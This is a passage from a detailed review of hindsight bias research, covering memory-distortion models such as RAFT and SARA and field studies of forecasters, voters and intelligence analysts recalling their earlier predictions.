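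The recalled expectations had moved about 7 points towards the ending on average, and more in the older group. Older adults who remembered fewer of the scenarios showed more bias. This shift is small, but it appeared within 15 minutes, when participants still had a good chance of remembering their answers.

Among older adults, the shift was about 13 points larger after bad endings than after good ones. This may partly be an artefact, because older participants had mostly expected things to go well (their average forecast was 76). If they forgot a forecast and guessed nearer the middle of the scale, their recalled forecast would move towards a bad ending and away from a good one, even if the ending had no influence. Groß and Bayen recommend that future studies add scenarios without endings, which would reveal such a drift. The drift would affect their overall result less, because each participant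 heard as many good endings as bad ones, so the two errors would largely cancel out.

### Misremembering a forecast while admitting surprise

Groß and Bayen also measured the other two components of hindsight bias, inevitability and foreseeability. Participants rated statements such as "I know how the situation will turn out" before hearing the ending, and rated them again in the past tense afterwards. Foreseeability dropped by about 13 points out of 100 and inevitability by about 9, and both dropped further after bad endings. If hindsight bias were a single thing, these ratings should have risen as the recalled expectations moved towards the ending.

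So the same people who misremembered their expectations as closer to the outcome also said that they had been less able to foresee it. When judging reported updates, this means that someone who says "I didn't see that coming" may still misremember what they expected, even though the admission makes their memory seem more trustworthy.

Groß and Bayen think the ratings fell because the scenarios did not explain why things turned out as they did, and people find an outcome inevitable only when they can explain it. Participants' optimism may also have contributed. Someone who expects a good outcome can sincerely claim beforehand to know how things will turn out, and has to withdraw that claim when the outcome is bad.

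The scenarios were imaginary and the ratings were not probabilities, so the result might not carry over to forecasts of real events. But research on elections has produced similar results. In *How many hindsight biases are there?*, Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) found that memory distortion and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes went in opposite directions. They concluded that there are three partly independent hindsight biases.

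Roese and Vohs prefer to treat the three components as levels, with memory distortion at the bottom, inevitability in the middle and foreseeability at the top. They cite a 2010 experiment by Nestler, Blank and Egloff as evidence that one level can change without the others. But if beliefs at a higher level influence the one below, a drop in foreseeability should tend to lower inevitability, and both did fall in Groß and Bayen's data. Memory distortion moved in the opposite direction, which fits separate biases better, although Roese and Vohs claim only a partial link between the levels. In either case, asking people whether an outcome surprised them is a poor substitute for checking their recorded prior.

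### The average effect across studies

Two meta-analyses have estimated the overall size of hindsight bias. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgements people gave, which they call small. They estimate that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome they learned about, and that in some conditions it would change nobody's.

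*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. This is close to the other estimate, a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. If answers are normally distributed, a d of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome made no difference.

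The narrow confidence interval is for the average effect, and single studies can differ from that average a good deal. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts like the height of the Eiffel Tower. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what forecasters predict. They also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, find less of it.

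These averages cover hindsight research as a whole, so they do not measure how far people misremember forecasts in particular. The individual studies also do not show which design produces the larger effect, because Berthet's values of d for the memory design are not comparable with those from the replications of Fischhoff's hypothetical design.

The average error can also be modest when the errors on the most important events are large. By Fischhoff and Beyth's line for events that happened, the recalled probability is about 4 points too high for a recorded 80%, 23 points too high for 50%, and 41 points too high for 20%. Competent forecasters give high probabilities to most of the events that happen, so their average error may be small. Their largest errors will be on the few events they thought unlikely, which should have changed their minds most.

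## Explanations of how the remembered prior goes wrong

A forecaster who tries to recall an old probability can remember the number or, if they have forgotten it, reconstruct what it probably was. In the Nixon study, Fischhoff and Beyth invited students to do both and could not tell which answers were remembered and which were reconstructed. According to Bernstein and colleagues, most researchers now think that when people misremember their own earlier answers, the bias arises mainly during reconstruction, but they disagree about how knowing the outcome affects that process.

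### Separating retrieval from reconstruction

*Decomposing the hindsight bias* (Erdfelder and Buchner, 1998) introduced a statistical model for estimating how often people retrieve their original answer and how often they rebuild it. The model requires numerical questions and the memory design, including control questions.

Groß and Bayen (2017) give the example of a participant who guesses that Agatha Christie wrote 54 detective stories and then learns that she wrote 66. The participant may recall her guess as exactly 54, as a number between 54 and 66, as 66 itself, as something above 66, or as something below 54. The same five patterns exist for people who guessed too high, which makes ten. Researchers count how often each pattern occurs and look for the parameter values that make those counts most likely. Four parameters matter most:

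- rC is the probability of retrieving the original estimate on a control question.
- rE is the probability of retrieving it after learning the answer.
- b is the probability that the answer biases the reconstruction when retrieval fails.
- c is the probability that a biased reconstruction simply repeats the correct answer.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions of each kind.

| | Recalled exactly | Moved towards the answer | Moved away from it |
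|---|---|---|---|
| Control questions | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Questions with the answer shown | 36 | 48 | 16 |

If we ignore lucky matches, rC is 0.40 and rE is 0.36, so learning the answer prevented 4 retrievals in 100. On the control questions, wrong recollections moved towards the answer as often as away from it. So if 16 moved away after people learned the answer, about 16 should have moved towards it by chance. Chance doesn't explain the other 32 of the 48, which are half of the 64 failed retrievals, so b is 0.5. If 2 of those 32 repeated the correct answer, c would be about 0.06. The full model has nine more parameters to allow for complications such as lucky matches.

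In *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias*, Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues (2015) fitted the model to real answers from 62 younger and 60 older adults. The participants tried to recall their estimates for 54 general-knowledge questions after about 90 minutes, and the researchers used 50 of these to fit the model.

| | rC | rE | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
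| Younger adults | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 | under 0.001 |
| Older adults | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

For every 100 questions, then, learning the answer led the younger adults to retrieve about 3 fewer of their original estimates and biased about 23 of their reconstructions (35% of the 67 estimates they could not retrieve). The drop in retrieval was not statistically significant in this group, but it matches the average difference between rC and rE (0.03, range −0.05 to 0.22) across 34 experimental conditions in a review that Coolin and colleagues cite. In experiments like these, learning the answer distorts remembered estimates mainly by biasing reconstruction.

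The parameter b measures how often the answer biases a reconstruction, not by how much, so recalling 54 as 55 counts the same as recalling it as 65. The model would also be harder to apply to forecasts, because people tend to give round probabilities. Someone who has forgotten saying 60% and guesses a multiple of ten will often be right by luck.

### Starting from the outcome

Fischhoff suggested in 1975 that people might rebuild an old judgement by anchoring, which means starting from a number they have in mind and adjusting it. Bernstein and colleagues describe someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres high and then learns that it is 324. Having forgotten her guess, she starts from 324 and moves down, because she knows she didn't know the answer. But people tend to adjust too little, so she stops at, say, 200. A forecaster who knows that an event happened would start from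 100% and adjust down too little.

How far people adjust seems to depend on how accurate they think their original answers were. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Schwarz and Stahlberg, who told some participants that their original answers had been close to the truth and others that they had been too high or too low. Participants who believed they had been close showed more hindsight bias. This makes sense if they were reconstructing their answers, because someone who thinks she was nearly right has little reason to move far from the truth. A forecaster who thinks her record is good might make the same mistake.

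Coolin and colleagues provide some evidence that the outcome comes to mind even when people try to ignore it. They gave participants the Stroop test, in which people must name the colour a word is printed in and resist reading the word. Older adults who did worse on the test made more biased reconstructions. Younger adults showed no such relationship, perhaps because their test scores varied less.

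### Drawing on different memories

Unlike anchoring alone, the SARA model (selective activation and reconstructive anchoring; Pohl, Eisenhauer and Hardt, 2003) can explain why the same outcome produces a large bias in one story and none in another. In this model, people make an estimate by drawing on a sample of what they know about the subject. Learning the outcome then strengthens the associations between the question and the memories that fit the outcome. When people later try to rebuild their estimate, the outcome also acts as a cue for those memories. Even if they reason carefully, they may get a number too close to the outcome because they are reasoning from a different sample.

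Bernstein and colleagues illustrate this with a 2012 study by Yopchick and Kim, whose participants read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Some read that the Hutu had won and that they had better discipline. When asked how likely a Hutu victory would have seemed to someone who didn't know the result, they gave higher estimates than participants who really didn't know it. Participants given an irrelevant fact instead, such as that the Hutu had begun by marching west, showed no bias. When the story favoured the Hutu but the Tutsi won, the bias reversed. SARA explains all three results, because a fact about Hutu discipline brings to mind other reasons for a Hutu victory, whoever won.

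These participants were estimating another person's view, so the study does not show that the same thing happens to a person's own recorded number. A 1999 study by Carli, which Roese and Vohs describe, gives better evidence about memory. Participants read about a romantic encounter, and some read that it ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending.

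### Filling gaps in what one knew

Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer offer a more detailed mechanism in *Hindsight Bias: A By-product of Knowledge Updating*. Their model, RAFT ("reconstruction after feedback with Take The Best"), covers choices between two options. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) explain it with the story of Peter, a colleague who bet before the 2000 US election that Al Gore would win. After George W. Bush won, Peter remembered picking Bush.

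According to RAFT, Peter made his original choice using a shortcut called Take The Best. He compared the candidates on a list of cues, starting with the most reliable, and stopped at the first cue on which one candidate had a "yes" and the other did not.

| Cue | Gore | Bush, before the result | Bush, after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to maintain prosperity | ? | ? | ? |
| Charismatic | no | ? | yes |
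| Sitting president | no | no | no |
| From the party in power | yes | no | no |

Before the election, Peter had to go to the bottom of the list to find a reason to pick Gore. After Bush won, Peter replaced the question mark beside Bush's charisma with a "yes", because charismatic candidates tend to win. When he later forgot his choice and went through the list again, he stopped at the second cue and concluded that he must have picked Bush.

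Hertwig and colleagues report evidence for both steps from two studies. In one, participants learned health facts about fictional insurance applicants and judged which of two applicants had higher blood pressure. After they learned the right answers, their memories of the facts shifted towards those answers more often than away from them. Among participants who had not learned the answers, the shifts went equally often in each direction. RAFT's predictions from the remembered facts matched 83.5% of the recalled choices in one study and 69.5% in the other.

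RAFT also implies that people who know more should show less bias, because they have fewer gaps in their knowledge for the outcome to fill. Hertwig and colleagues simulated people comparing the populations of German cities, and those who knew 30% of the relevant facts showed about seven times as much bias as those who knew 90%. The researchers treat this as support for RAFT, because Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had found less hindsight bias among people familiar with a task. However, Roese and Vohs point out that a later meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which included more studies and defined expertise more tightly, found no relationship between expertise and bias, so the effect RAFT predicts may not exist.

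Hertwig and colleagues limit RAFT to choices and suggest SARA for numerical estimates. A forecaster who recorded 20% and recalls 45% may well have filled gaps in memory the way RAFT describes, but the RAFT experiments did not test this.

### Is the bias a by-product of learning?

Hoffrage and colleagues conclude that hindsight bias is a by-product of a useful process, which challenges the view that it is simply irrational. Peter should learn something about Bush from the election. Suppose that before the election he thought Bush was equally likely to be charismatic or not, and that charismatic candidates win 60% of the time and others 40%. Bush's victory then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of charisma, so Peter should become 60% confident that Bush is charismatic. This could help him predict Bush's next election.

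But like the analyst in Hedden's cancer example, Peter can learn the right lesson and still recall his earlier answer wrongly. To reconstruct his choice correctly, he would have to put the question mark back, so his improved knowledge makes him less reliable about his old bet.

People also don't have to give up accurate memories in order to learn. Hoffrage and colleagues found that helping participants recall what they had known reduced the bias. It is also unclear whether people with more hindsight bias learn better. Roese and Vohs cite a 2009 study by Biais and Weber in which investment bankers who showed more of the bias earned less. This correlation may reflect other differences between the bankers, but one would not expect it if the bias were mainly a sign of efficient learning.

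### Making sense of a surprise

RAFT and SARA describe fairly automatic changes in memory. In 2003 Pezzo proposed that people also produce hindsight bias by deliberately explaining what happened. An outcome that matches their expectations needs no explanation and so produces little bias, but a surprising one makes them look for causes. If they find a convincing explanation, the outcome comes to seem predictable. Otherwise, they remain surprised and may conclude that they could never have predicted it, even if they had given it a reasonable chance beforehand.

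Bernstein and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Calvillo and Gomes that fits this pattern. Participants watched traffic animations, some of which ended in a crash, and then judged when a first-time viewer would realise a crash was coming. They showed no hindsight bias for unsurprising crashes. When a crash was moderately surprising, they thought a first-time viewer would realise sooner than they had themselves, and when it was very surprising, they thought the viewer would realise later than they had.

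The theory predicts that people who can explain a result will understate how far it moved them, while people who remain baffled may overstate it. But the crash study measured beliefs about other viewers, so it doesn't show that baffled people remember their own forecasts as lower than they were. In Groß and Bayen's experiment, people who said they were surprised still remembered their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been.

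If explaining an outcome takes effort, distracting people should reduce the bias. In 2008, Nestler, Blank and von Collani found that participants keeping a two-digit number in mind showed hindsight bias, but those keeping an eight-digit number in mind did not. Bernstein and colleagues note that participants were distracted both while learning the answers and while recalling their own, so the distraction could have reduced the bias at either stage.

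A different kind of memory load seems to have the opposite effect. In *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, Kaida and Kaida (2023) gave 31 people 20 numerical questions and another 32 people the same 20 plus 30 more. Participants memorised the correct answers and, three and a half hours later, tried to recall their own estimates. On the 20 shared questions, the people with the longer list showed more hindsight bias.

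One would expect this if people with more to remember forget more of their estimates and have to rebuild them. The errors that went away from the answer were also larger in the long-list group, which suggests that they had forgotten more in general. But participants repeated each question until they knew its answer, and those with the longer list needed more repetitions (1.84 on average, against 1.32). Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Wood in which hearing the correct answer three times instead of once increased the bias, so repetition could explain some of the difference between the groups. Kaida and Kaida present the experiment as pilot data, and their effect sizes contain errors. They give a d of 10.79 for the main comparison, but their test statistic implies about 1.1.

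### Wanting to look competent

People may also prefer to remember having been right. But wanting to look competent doesn't always produce hindsight bias, because someone responsible for a bad outcome looks better if nobody could have foreseen it. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Mark and Mellor in which workers who had lost their jobs rated the layoffs as less foreseeable than colleagues who had kept theirs did. In a later stock market game, players who had lost heavily rated the result as less foreseeable than people who had gained or only watched did.

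Other studies found the reverse. Tykocinski asked people to imagine hurrying to a shop for a discount on a watch. Those who imagined arriving too late judged their outcome to have been more likely all along than those who imagined arriving in time did. Tykocinski proposed that people find a disappointment easier to bear if it was bound to happen.

To reconcile these findings, Pezzo and Pezzo (2007) suggest that people who can blame something outside themselves will see a bad outcome as inevitable, while people who might have to blame themselves will call it unpredictable unless their own fault is too obvious to deny. This is plausible, but it can explain almost any result unless researchers measure who or what people would blame before they measure the bias.

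Roese and Vohs think such motives affect judgements of foreseeability more than memory for a number. If so, motives should distort remarks like "I expected this" more than recalled probabilities. A trader who explains a loss by saying "nobody saw this coming" is claiming a large update, and has a reason to exaggerate it. But motives can't fully explain hindsight bias, since it also appears for trivia questions and in anonymous online experiments, where people have little to gain by looking clever.

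### How the wording of the task contributes

Salmen and colleagues, who ran one of these anonymous experiments, argue that participants are partly responding to what the experimenter seems to want. If the experimenter prints the outcome in the question and then tells people to ignore it, this draws attention to the outcome, so people may assume it is relevant. When the same question appears again without the outcome, they may infer that a different answer is now appropriate. This would explain why the students in the experiment stopped favouring the outcome once it was no longer shown.

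The students also judged another scenario in the usual order, giving its outcome a probability of 49.8% before learning it and 62.8% when it was on the page. So the bias depended on the wording in both orders, which is hard to explain if learning an outcome changes memory irreversibly. Removing the outcome from the page may have reduced the bias by changing what students thought the experimenter wanted, or by removing a reminder that brought to mind facts that fit the outcome, as SARA would suggest.

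Two weeks later, 64 of the 90 students judged the scenarios again without the outcome on the page, and Salmen and colleagues told them to answer as they had when it was absent. Their answers resembled the last ones they had given. The average was 54.2% for scenarios they had last judged without the outcome and 63.2% for those they had last judged with it. In the second case, the students failed to return to their original uninformed estimates, which had averaged about 50%. People who have described their earlier view in light of an outcome may later remember that description.

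The students were poor judges of their own memories. In 36 of 128 cases, they said they remembered exactly how they had responded to a scenario. Their estimates in these cases averaged about 68%, compared with 54% when they only recognised the scenario and 43% for scenarios they had not seen before. Some may have correctly remembered the wrong answer, since they had judged each scenario both with and without the outcome. Even so, a person's claim to remember a prior exactly is weak evidence that the recalled prior is right.

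### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias rarely reduces it, which helps to test these accounts. Salmen and colleagues explained the bias to all their participants beforehand and still found it. Anchoring, SARA and RAFT can all explain this, because people who know about the bias still can't tell which of their memories the outcome has brought to mind or altered. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the failure of warnings as well.

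Telling people that the answer they learned was false does eliminate the bias, according to two studies that Bernstein and colleagues cite, one of them by Erdfelder and Buchner. Fischhoff had suggested that people absorb an outcome into memory automatically and without noticing, and these results suggest that they can at least undo the effect. But Blank and colleagues describe one of the two studies as limited to rather artificial trivia questions, and the method can't help with a real outcome that nobody doubts.

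Other measures make the original answer easier to retrieve. Kaida and Kaida cite a 1988 study by Hell and colleagues in which the bias was smaller when participants had given reasons for their estimates at the time, and when they could earn money by remembering the estimates accurately. Forecasters can easily write down their reasons, but they have to do it before the outcome is known.

Roese and Vohs recommend that people who have learned an outcome think of reasons why things might have turned out differently. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, doctors read a case history with several possible diagnoses and learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, though they still showed some. Under SARA, the extra reasons would reduce the bias by bringing back memories that the outcome had made harder to recall.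 On the sense-making account, they would reduce it by making the doctors' explanation of the outcome less convincing.

Roese and Vohs describe experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), and related studies, in which people who listed two ways that things could have turned out differently showed less hindsight bias than people who listed ten. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. So a complete theory must include how hard it feels to think of alternatives, as well as their content. Neither SARA nor RAFT includes this difficulty. All the studies that Roese and Vohs cite for this comparison involved Sanna or Schwarz, so replications by other researchers would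 be useful.

Roese and Vohs advise considering no more than two or three alternatives. This may make a reconstructed prior less biased on average, but it can't recover a forgotten number. If a forecaster recalls 45%, thinks of two reasons why the event might not have happened, and lowers the figure to 35%, the new figure is closer to a recorded prior of 20% but further from one of 50%.

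## Field studies of voters, the public and professional forecasters

People in laboratory experiments rarely care about the facts they estimate, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and they can forget about their estimates when the session ends. A voter or an intelligence analyst may care a great deal about an outcome and follow the news about it for months. Several researchers have therefore collected forecasts of real events and later asked the forecasters to recall them, as Fischhoff and Beyth did with Nixon's trips.

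### Elections

*Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of elections in the United States, Israel and Germany, most of which found hindsight bias. In Powell's study of the 1984 US elections, students recalled predicting higher vote shares and better chances for the eventual winners than they had predicted beforehand. Tykocinski asked Israeli students before an election how good each candidate's chances of becoming prime minister were, and afterwards how good they had been. The answers shifted towards the result even among students who had voted for a losing candidate.

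Some of the effects were small or inconsistent. Before Hawaii's 1982 election for governor, Synodinos asked one group of students to predict the vote. Two days after the election, he asked another group to answer as if they did not know the result. The two groups' estimates of the vote shares did not differ overall, although the second group was more confident.

Chen and colleagues ran a study around Taiwan's 2014 mayoral elections. Twenty-six people predicted how the two main candidates in each of six cities would split the vote. After the elections, 24 of them returned, on average 57 days after their first session. They saw the results and then tried to recall their original predictions.

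Chen and colleagues report that 88% of these people showed hindsight bias, with an average size of 7.75 percentage points. Both figures are easy to misread. The 88% are the people whose memory moved towards the result in at least one of the six races, and random errors could produce the same figure. If each recollection had a 30% chance of moving towards the result and a 30% chance of moving away, 88% of people would have at least one recollection that moved towards it.

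The 7.75 points seem to be an average of only the recollections that moved towards the result. One participant is listed with a shift of 30 points but moved towards the result in just one race. For 30 to be the average over all six races, the shift in that race would have to be 180 points. The individual results imply 55 shifts towards the result among 144 recollections, and averaging these shifts over all 144 gives about 2.6 points. Even this is too high if some of the other recollections moved away from the result.

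The participants also tried to recall their predictions while an fMRI scanner measured their brain activity. Parts of the frontal lobes were more active for races on which a person showed hindsight bias than for other races. Earlier researchers had linked these areas to revising a belief after new information, so Chen and colleagues suggest that participants were reconstructing their predictions. This evidence is weak because the same areas are active in other tasks, such as suppressing unwanted memories. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants started from the result and adjusted, or thought the question through again.

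### The COVID-19 pandemic

Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to estimate future COVID-19 cases and deaths in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, participants learned the current counts and tried to recall their estimates. Among the 175 people in the analysis, recalled estimates were closer to the true counts than the original estimates were, by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation of people's answers (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.32).

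The researchers had planned to withhold half of the outcomes to see how far memories drifted without them, but a programming error showed participants every outcome. The lack of a comparison is a serious gap because people's guesses about case counts can be far off. Someone who had guessed much too high and then forgotten the number would probably make a less extreme guess the second time, which would usually be closer to the truth even without hindsight bias. Even the planned comparison would have been imperfect, since participants could have learned the withheld counts from the news.

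Only 185 of the 473 people with usable forecasts came back and gave usable answers, and the researchers then excluded ten whose original estimates were extreme. Those who returned may have followed the pandemic more closely, or remembered their forecasts better, than those who dropped out.

In a second experiment, 304 new people learned the counts and estimated what an equally smart person of their own age would have said two months earlier. Their answers were also closer to the truth than the real forecasts (d = 0.47). So they overestimated what others had known, as Fischhoff's students did in his third experiment.

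The people who misremembered their own estimates nonetheless rated the pandemic as unforeseeable in both sessions, and that rating rose by only 0.17 on a seven-point scale. The pandemic had begun before the first session, so the ratings don't compare views from before and after it began.

### A soccer match

Li, Guo and Hwang (2025), in *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, surveyed 84 members of two Korean university teams an hour before the teams played each other. The participants said who would win and how confident they were, and all of them picked their own team. A late penalty decided the match 1–0. Four days later, the researchers asked the participants to recall their confidence.

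| Group | Number | Original confidence | Recalled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners who played | 16 | 70.3% | 71.6% |
| Winners who did not play | 27 | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Losers who played | 18 | 68.3% | 65.0% |
| Losers who did not play | 23 | 69.1% | 68.7% |

Hindsight bias should raise the winners' recalled confidence and lower the losers', so the fact that average confidence across all 84 players hardly changed is not evidence against it. The two teams' recalled confidence did shift in these directions. The difference between the teams was statistically significant but tiny, with an average shift towards the result of about 1.4 points. Only the losers who had played changed significantly as a group, and six of them recalling a figure 10 points too low would be enough to produce their average change.

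Li and colleagues had expected the losing players to show less bias than teammates who had not played, because people who feel responsible for a defeat might prefer to call it unforeseeable. To explain the result, they suggested that the players blamed the referee for the penalty or felt more disappointed than those teammates. But the difference between losers who played and losers who did not was not statistically significant, so neither explanation is needed yet.

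Comparing winners with losers is also a poor test of motives. A player who had said 70% could lower the recalled figure by up to 70 points after losing, but could raise it by at most 30 after winning. The same problem arises with elections. Li and colleagues cite Tykocinski's finding that voters disappointed by a result judged it to have been more likely than pleased voters did. But the disappointed voters may have started with different forecasts, and researchers can't randomly decide whose candidate wins.

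The abstract also reports significant hindsight bias in players' confidence about the score. However, every losing player had predicted a win, so their predicted scores must have been wrong. The losers who played recalled slightly more confidence in those scores than they had reported, which is the opposite of hindsight bias.

### Tetlock's experts

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, a psychologist, explains that he began to track experts who forecast politics for a living because people could explain very well in hindsight what virtually nobody had foreseen. His first subjects were specialists on the Soviet Union.

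In 1988 Tetlock asked experts for the probability that the Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union within five years. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In 1992 and 1993 he reminded the experts of the question and asked them to recall their answers. The probabilities they recalled were on average 31 percentage points too high, according to a passage from *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, quoted in The Independent (2022). One expert who had said 20% recalled saying 70%.

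An expert who had said 20% and made the average error would recall 51%, and so would report that the party's fall had moved them by 49 points instead of 80. The expert could also underrate what the fall implied for other one-party states, because learning that an event has happened can multiply another probability by up to 5 if the event's prior was 20%, but by at most about 2 if it was 51%.

The 31-point figure comes from a single question about an event that surprised most observers. Many of the recorded probabilities were therefore low, which left room to misremember them as much higher, so the figure should not be treated as the usual error for experts. The quoted passage also omits how many experts took part and how widely their errors varied.

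Experts also received news other than the outcome between the forecast and the recall. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and an expert might reasonably have raised the estimate to 50% soon afterwards. If the expert later remembered that figure as the answer from 1988, the mistake would be about the date. A recall study with only one early forecast can't distinguish this mistake from hindsight bias.

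### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock's larger project, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, list hindsight bias among the phenomena that the project confirmed outside the laboratory. According to Collins's summary, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, the experts typically rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Many later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

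Tetlock sorted the experts by thinking style into hedgehogs and foxes, names he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine ideas that may conflict. Foxes forecast more accurately, and according to Collins they were also less prone to hindsight effects, although he does not say by how much.

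The foxes' better forecasts may explain part of this difference, since a high forecast for an event that happens leaves less room to overstate it when recalling it. Only a comparison of foxes and hedgehogs who had recorded the same probability would show whether foxes remember better.

The foxes also changed their minds more. Tetlock used the odds experts had placed on the possible outcomes to calculate how far a surprising result should shift their beliefs. Foxes moved about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs about 19%. If a result should have lowered an expert's confidence in a theory from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 52% and a typical hedgehog to about 64%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

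Misremembering may help explain why hedgehogs updated their beliefs so little. Collins, paraphrasing Tetlock, writes that it is hard to tell people they got something wrong if they think they got it right. But refusing to give up a theory could also lead experts to misremember their forecasts as fitting it. Tetlock and colleagues say hedgehogs have a stronger need for closure, meaning a preference for firm answers. Experts with a strong need for closure were especially reluctant to admit mistakes.

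Tetlock's researchers sometimes pointed out to experts that their memory differed from the record. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, a New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, writes that the experts sometimes became defensive. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that one hedgehog suggested hindsight bias is useful because it unclutters the mind. These anecdotes do not show how many experts accepted the correction.

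An expert can also accept the recorded probability and still deny having been wrong. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common defences, that the predicted event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. For example, an expert who had given the Soviet party's fall a 10% chance could point out that hardliners nearly reversed the reforms in the coup of August 1991. The expert would then remember the prior correctly from the record, but might still learn little from the party's fall.

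### Intelligence analysts, their readers and their overseers

Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA officer, described how hindsight distorts judgements of intelligence work in a 1978 article that the CIA (1999) later published as a book chapter. Suppose an analyst gives a coup a 20% chance, and it happens. Heuer's account implies that the analyst would remember having thought it more likely and be too satisfied with the forecast. An official who read the report would underestimate how much it added. A committee investigating the failure would think the signs were clearer than they were and blame the analyst for missing them.

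Heuer concludes that analysts' judgements are worse than analysts think but better than others believe. His evidence comes mostly from Fischhoff's experiments on students, including the Nixon and Gurkha studies. For his conclusions about people who read the reports, he relies on an experiment in which about 320 people answered 75 factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One group then saw 25 of the same questions with the right answers circled and tried to repeat their original responses. Another group saw 25 new questions with the right answers marked and tried to respond as if they had not seen those answers.

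People who saw new questions were like an official judging how much a report had taught them. They overestimated what they would have known on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 in another. They also exaggerated their knowledge more than people recalling earlier answers did. Answering beforehand may therefore reduce the error, an effect for which the Nixon study gave only weak evidence.

Heuer tried to test real analysts, but he found few suitable ones because CIA estimates rarely gave a numerical probability for an event that then clearly happened or did not happen. He asked these analysts to recall their estimates. The results leaned towards hindsight bias, but he admits that they were not clear-cut and the conditions were far from ideal. His claim that analysts, readers and overseers all show the bias is therefore mainly an extrapolation from students, though a reasonable one given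 how widely psychologists have found it.

The overseers' mistake gives agencies a reason to protect themselves. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue that agencies must predict events that may be inherently unpredictable, and take the blame for both false alarms and missed events. Tetlock and Mellers want political opponents to agree on transparent measures of accuracy to replace a cycle of blame that rewards symbolic reforms.

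Heuer proposes the simpler step of imagining the opposite outcome. He suggests that analysts ask whether it would have surprised them, that readers ask whether they would have believed a report that said the opposite, and that overseers ask whether the opposite outcome would have been predictable from the same information. He says only that this may help. Arkes and colleagues reduced the bias among neuropsychologists with a similar method, asking them to give a reason for each possible diagnosis.

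### Expertise, stakes and knowing that a record exists

The errors in these studies differ greatly in size, but so do the conditions under which people made them.

| Event | People who recalled forecasts | Time from forecast to recall | Average shift towards the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer match | 84 | 4 days | 1.4 points |
| Taiwan mayoral elections | 24 | 6 to 11 weeks | At most 2.6 points of vote share |
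| COVID-19 cases and deaths | 175 | 8 to 10 weeks | About 0.25 standard deviations |
| Fall of the Soviet Communist Party | Not stated | 4 to 5 years | 31 points |

The Soviet experts made by far the largest errors in percentage points, but they also had the longest time to forget and faced the most surprising outcome. The table therefore shows that expertise is not enough to prevent the error, but not whether expertise makes it larger or smaller.

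Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and their results conflict. Chen and colleagues cite a study of the 2012 US presidential election in which Calvillo and Rutchick found less memory distortion among people who knew more about politics. Li and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which expert baseball batters showed less hindsight bias than novices. But Guilbault and colleagues found no relationship between expertise and hindsight bias across many studies. Expertise may reduce the bias where people get quick, clear feedback, as batters do, but these studies differ too much to test that idea.

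Heuer expected the bias to be worse among professionals, because their careers and self-esteem depend on having been right. The soccer players' small shifts do not refute him, since the players had only a few numbers to remember for a few days. The effect of high stakes probably depends on what people stand to gain. Offering people money for accurate recall reduced the bias in the study by Hell and colleagues, but an analyst facing an inquiry benefits from having been right, which could lead the analyst to remember past judgments as better than they were.

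Knowing that a record exists does not eliminate the error either. Tetlock's experts were talking to the man who had collected their forecasts, and the soccer players read that the questions measured how accurate their predictions had been. But none of them had much to lose by misremembering, and Tetlock had promised anonymity to the experts in his larger project.

Public forecasting tournaments remove that protection. Tetlock and colleagues argue that the prospect of being proved wrong in public makes people more self-critical and less inclined to justify themselves. They report little overconfidence among forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies from 2011. Those results concern new forecasts, so to learn whether public scoring also improves memory, researchers would have to ask tournament forecasters to recall their old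 numbers before looking them up.

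## Studies of people who changed their minds without learning any outcome

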